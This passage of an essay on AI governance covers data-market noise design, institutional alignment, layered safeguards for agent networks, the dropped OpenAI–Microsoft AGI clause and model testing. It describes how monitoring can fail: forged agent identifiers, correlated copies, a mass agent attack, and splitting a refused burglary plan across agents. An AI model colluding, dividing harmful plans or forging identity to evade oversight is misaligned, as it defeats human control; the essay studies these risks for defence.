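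The platform gives people access to credit for a fee. It also uses their data to improve its service, so both sides gain. But the fees don't cover its costs, so it sells the data to other companies for purposes such as market research. The platform and the buyers gain, while the users get nothing new and lose control of their private information. Many users may leave, and then the platform will have less data to sell.

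In Jordan's solution, the platform promises to add *noise*, or random errors, to the data before selling them. A contract states how much noise, and an auditor can check the amount.

A simple way to add noise to records of whether customers have ever missed a payment is to toss a coin for each customer. If it lands heads, the platform reports the truth. If it lands tails, the platform tosses again and reports "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. If 20% of customers have really missed a payment, about 35% will be marked "yes" (half of 20% plus half of 50%). A buyer who knows the method can work back to the true 20%. But only 43% of the customers marked "yes" will have really missed one, so a "yes" proves little about any one of them.

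With the noise added, the buyer would need nearly six times as many records to estimate the true share as accurately, so it will pay less for each one. The platform therefore has to choose between adding more noise to attract users and adding less to attract buyers.

Jordan treats this as a *Stackelberg game*, in which one player moves first and anticipates how the others will respond. The platform announces a noise level, then users decide whether to join and buyers decide what to pay. Jordan gives no figures, so the example below uses invented ones, in which each user costs the platform $2 more than she pays in fees.

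| Noise | Users who join | Price per user's data | Platform's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | $10 | $160 |
| Moderate | 70 | $6 | $280 |
| Fairly heavy | 80 | $4 | $160 |
| Heavy | 90 | $1 | −$90 |

A platform without competitors would choose moderate noise. Suppose a second platform offers the same service, and users prefer whichever gives them more privacy. If both choose moderate noise, they share the 70 users and make $140 each. If one switches to fairly heavy noise, it gets all 80 users and makes $160. The other has to follow, and they end up with $80 each. Users get more privacy even though no regulator has required it.

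This works only if users can compare noise levels and leave. Someone who urgently needs a loan and has only one possible lender can't do either. The contract would also have to limit repeated sales, not just the noise in each copy. If the platform tossed new coins every month, a company that bought eleven monthly copies could take the majority answer for each customer and be right for about 97% of them.

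Jordan has also helped design a real market for recorded music. On an ordinary streaming service, listeners pay the platform or hear its advertisements, and the platform has little incentive to pass much on to musicians. Jordan's design adds brands that need music. A model matches a brand with a song, the brand pays the musician at once, and other brands can see how audiences react. The company United Masters uses this design and has signed more than 1.5 million musicians. Jordan sits on its board, and the number of musicians doesn't measure their earnings. Still, the example shows that engineers can build markets like this without waiting for a theory of intelligence.

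The main weakness of market design as an alternative to AGI is that market designers still need to know what AI systems can do. Jordan expects both platforms and data buyers to be machine learning systems. The more capable these systems are, the more likely they are to find loopholes such as the monthly copies, so a good designer will want to know how capable they might become.

### Roles, checks and trustworthy members

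Evans and colleagues, who regard intelligence as fundamentally social, want developers to put as much effort into institutions for AI agents as into the agents themselves. Developers now often make models behave well through *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people rate a model's answers and the model is trained to give answers like the ones they prefer. Evans and colleagues compare this to a parent correcting a child, and doubt it can work for billions of agents.

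Evans and colleagues propose *institutional alignment*, which relies on roles and rules more than on the character of any one agent. A courtroom works because "judge", "attorney" and "jury" are well-defined positions that different people can fill. In the same way, an AI at a labour ministry could check whether a company's hiring software discriminates, and a court's AI could check whether another ministry's risk assessments are constitutional. They say that no concentration of intelligence, human or artificial, should regulate itself.

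But a courtroom doesn't work if the judge takes bribes and the jurors don't care about the evidence. Institutions can cope with some bad members, and a panel that decides by majority vote illustrates roughly how many. In the table, the panel has nine members, each independently corrupt with the probability shown.

| Chance that each member is corrupt | Chance of a corrupt majority |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.09% |
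| 40% | 27% |
| 60% | 73% |

A panel is much safer than a single judge when most people are trustworthy, but worse when most are corrupt, because it will outvote the occasional honest member. The American founders, whom Evans and colleagues invoke, seem to have understood this. One essay in *The Federalist* recommends setting ambition against ambition, but another, usually attributed to James Madison, says republican government needs more virtue in the people than any other kind.

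AI agents raise a further problem because many are copies of the same model. Three independent auditors that each miss 10% of violations will together miss only one in a thousand, but three copies of one auditor may well miss the same 10%. About 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face in July, so a panel drawn from those 1,200 would have been a poor check on the rest.

Institutional alignment therefore needs agents that are mostly trustworthy and don't all fail in the same way. Developers would still have to train and test individual agents, and governments would want auditors built by different companies. Evans and colleagues ask for AI systems with distinct values, which would help if the differences are real.

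Human institutions also rely on being able to punish people. A corrupt judge can lose her job and go to prison, but it is unclear what would deter an agent that its owner can delete and copy. In *Agent networks*, the governance adviser Mark Neely (2026) accepts that a person or a machine may fill a role equally well, but insists that a named person must answer for the whole system. Otherwise a company could blame the model, the model's developer could blame the company's instructions, and nobody would have to fix the problem.

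### Safeguards for a network

Neely was responding to an essay from the DeepMind Institute, which Google and Google DeepMind launched in September 2026 to encourage debate about AGI. *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, 2026) suggests that AGI may come from societies of agents that can do more together than any one model. It compares this to earlier evolutionary transitions, such as the origin of multicellular organisms. Neely quotes its view that the intelligence of such networks will lie in "the embedded rules, procedures, precedents, and feedback mechanisms" that connect the agents. If so, a safety inspection of the agents alone would miss much of what matters.

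Tomašev and colleagues propose a more detailed plan for this possibility. They point out that most safety methods assume a single powerful system that its developer can test and safeguard before release. A patchwork AGI might have no single developer, and its agents might collude or fail to coordinate even if each had passed its tests. The plan therefore has four layers of defence.

The first layer is the design of the market in which agents deal with one another. Agents would work in a controlled environment, separate from the open internet, the financial system and critical infrastructure. They would get outside data only through approved channels, and a person would check their work before it affected anything outside. The second layer is a minimum safety standard for each agent, the third is monitoring of the network, and the fourth is regulation. *Учёные Google DeepMind предложили готовить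 защиту от коллективного сверхинтеллекта* (2026), a Russian report on the proposal, also describes automatic mechanisms to stop suspicious exchanges, and rules for deciding whether a model's developer, an agent's owner or a network's organiser is liable for damage.

Tomašev and colleagues don't expect any one layer to be enough, but the combination could be strong if the layers fail for different reasons. If each of the four layers independently stops 80% of harmful actions, only 0.16% will get past all of them. Independence is hard to achieve because several layers depend on knowing which agent did what. The plan would identify agents by giving each one a cryptographic identifier linked to a responsible owner. If 5% of harmful agents could forge identifiers and use them to avoid every layer, slightly more than 5% of the harm would get through, however well the layers worked against other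 agents.

According to the Russian report, the researchers admit that people can copy or forge identifiers, that the necessary infrastructure doesn't yet exist at sufficient scale, and that watching every interaction may be too expensive. Human checks would also be expensive, since if agents produced a million results a day and each took one minute to check, the network would need more than 2,000 people working eight-hour days.

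A more basic difficulty is that agents are useful largely because they can act in the world. A business that wants an agent to book freight or pay suppliers has little use for one that can't access a bank, and it can hire a rival provider's agent that operates outside the controlled market. Tomašev and colleagues worry most about a patchwork AGI that emerges from a network nobody planned, but such a network is the kind least likely to form inside a controlled market. They allow for markets with partial barriers, and a government could require agents that do dangerous work to use one. Regulators could also introduce the identifiers and the liability rules without separating agents from the rest of the economy.

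### AGI in contracts and plans

People who use AGI as a threshold have to decide who judges whether a system has crossed it. In its 2018 charter, for example, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any careful project with similar values that came close to building AGI first. To keep that promise, OpenAI would have to recognise that a project was close to AGI before anyone had built it.

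The term "AGI" once had legal force in OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft. If OpenAI declared that it had achieved AGI, Microsoft could lose some of its rights to OpenAI's technology. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite reports that the two companies had agreed to recognise AGI only when OpenAI had systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. Profits are easier to verify than general intelligence, but they also depend on competitors, prices and taxes.

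Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) describes how the two companies removed the AGI clause from their contract. In October 2025 Microsoft secured its rights to OpenAI's technology until 2032, so that it would no longer lose them as soon as AGI arrived, and an independent panel was to decide whether AGI had arrived. In April 2026 the companies dropped the panel as well. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* confirms that the clause is gone and that Microsoft's licence, which is no longer exclusive, runs to 2032 regardless of technological progress. Microsoft (2026) describes the payments it will receive until 2030 as "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". OpenAI (2026) said the new terms gave both companies greater predictability.

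The two companies had billions of dollars at stake and excellent lawyers, and they replaced AGI with dates in their contract. They also had commercial reasons to renegotiate, including OpenAI's wish to sell through other cloud providers, so the change doesn't prove that no contract could define AGI. But it is good evidence that the term is a poor contractual trigger when the parties have opposite interests in whether it applies.

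The essay *AGI is not a milestone* predicted something like this after OpenAI released its o3 model in 2025. It contrasts AGI with the atomic bomb, which was a sensible milestone because nobody could miss the explosion and its effects were immediate. For AGI, no capability threshold stands out as the important one, and the effects will be slow because businesses will take years to reorganise around new systems. The essay concludes that a company's announcement of AGI would give nobody a reason to act.

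Mondaq's *Special Edition* reports that Brockman welcomed people to the AGI era at the end of OpenAI's briefing on Astra in September 2026, while conceding that the term was a "gray, fuzzy thing". Three days later Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said that AGI had already arrived. By then the Microsoft agreement no longer depended on either claim. OpenAI also rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, which Mondaq explains as meaning that the model can find unknown vulnerabilities and exploit well-protected systems unaided. That rating was much more useful than the announcement of AGI, because people could learn from it what the model could do and what they needed to protect.

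Defenders of AGI as a threshold can reply that the law often sets sharp cutoffs for gradual changes. Nobody matures overnight on her eighteenth birthday, but adulthood is still a useful legal category. However, a birth certificate shows when someone turns 18, and there is no equivalent for showing when a system becomes AGI. A regulator would have to choose a particular test, and the regulation would then depend on that test instead of the general idea of AGI.

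A general idea of AGI may be enough for rough planning. The DeepMind Institute introduces its work with "As we near AGI", and its first essays include a review of eleven policies for dealing with economic disruption. A government can prepare unemployment insurance for a period of rapid automation without knowing when it will start, but it does need to know how large the disruption might be. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) argue in *How and when does AGI transform the economy?* that tests of AI systems working alone miss an important part of this, because the economy will change when agents can coordinate well enough. Legg's emphasis on coordination is notable because he once defined intelligence for a single agent.

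### Testing one model at a time

Some policies focus on individual models and don't need a definition of AGI. Cadena 3's *Google DeepMind inaugura un instituto para ampliar el debate* describes Hassabis's proposal for a US-led standards body. Developers would at first submit their most advanced models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The body would eventually use secret tests so that companies couldn't prepare their models for them. Passing could become a condition of release in the United States.

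Evans and colleagues warn that thinking of AI as one enormous mind leads to "policies aimed at preventing a technology that may never exist". This is a fair criticism of a policy whose only purpose is to stop a lone machine from improving itself until it is all-powerful. But even a technology that may never exist can justify precautions, just as people sensibly insure their houses against fires that will probably never happen. Whether a precaution is justified depends on how likely the danger is, how bad it would be, and how burdensome the precaution is.

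The criticism doesn't apply to tests of what existing models can do. A model that can break into a well-protected computer system can do so whether its intelligence is its own, a product of human culture or a form of information retrieval. Testing the model before release is one of the few chances to prevent such break-ins, because the developer may not control who uses it afterwards.

Tests of single models have gaps. A model may refuse to plan a burglary but answer four harmless-looking questions about locks, alarms, guard rotas and escape routes. Four agents could each ask one question, and a fifth could combine the answers into a plan. A test that looked for a complete plan in one conversation would miss this.

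Scale causes another gap, even if agents never cooperate. If a model does something dangerous once in every 10,000 tasks, a tester who runs 1,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. A company that then runs 1,200 copies on 100 tasks each should expect about 12 dangerous incidents. More testing and mandatory incident reports after release could address this, but testers would need to test groups of agents for the burglary problem.

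### Would the advice change if the objection failed?

Even if psychologists proved that general intelligence belongs to individual minds, users of Jordan's credit platform would still want privacy, and data buyers would still want accurate records. Researchers would still mislead themselves if they pursued vague goals. Rowson would still think that the world suffers more from greed than from stupidity, and he could cite the finding, because his argument assumes that a machine might be very intelligent and still do harm.

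The safeguards for networks would also be needed if each agent had general intelligence, because the agents could still collude or hide a dangerous plan by dividing it up. Those risks depend on how agents behave together. Tomašev and colleagues say that AGI-level systems may also need this kind of governance if they interact. The law likewise treats conspiracy as a separate danger without denying that the conspirators have minds of their own.

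Evans and colleagues recommend that priorities shift towards groups because they claim that intelligence is inherently social. If that claim is wrong, this recommendation loses more support than their others, because they lose this reason for expecting the greatest power, and so perhaps the greatest danger, to come from groups. They would then need evidence about how groups and single models perform, which so far is mixed.

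If the critics are right about intelligence, policymakers have a reason to study networks in addition to testing individual models. A safety institute would still have to decide how to divide its staff between the two. Records of actual incidents would guide that decision better than a theory of intelligence, especially if investigators noted whether one agent could have caused the same damage alone.
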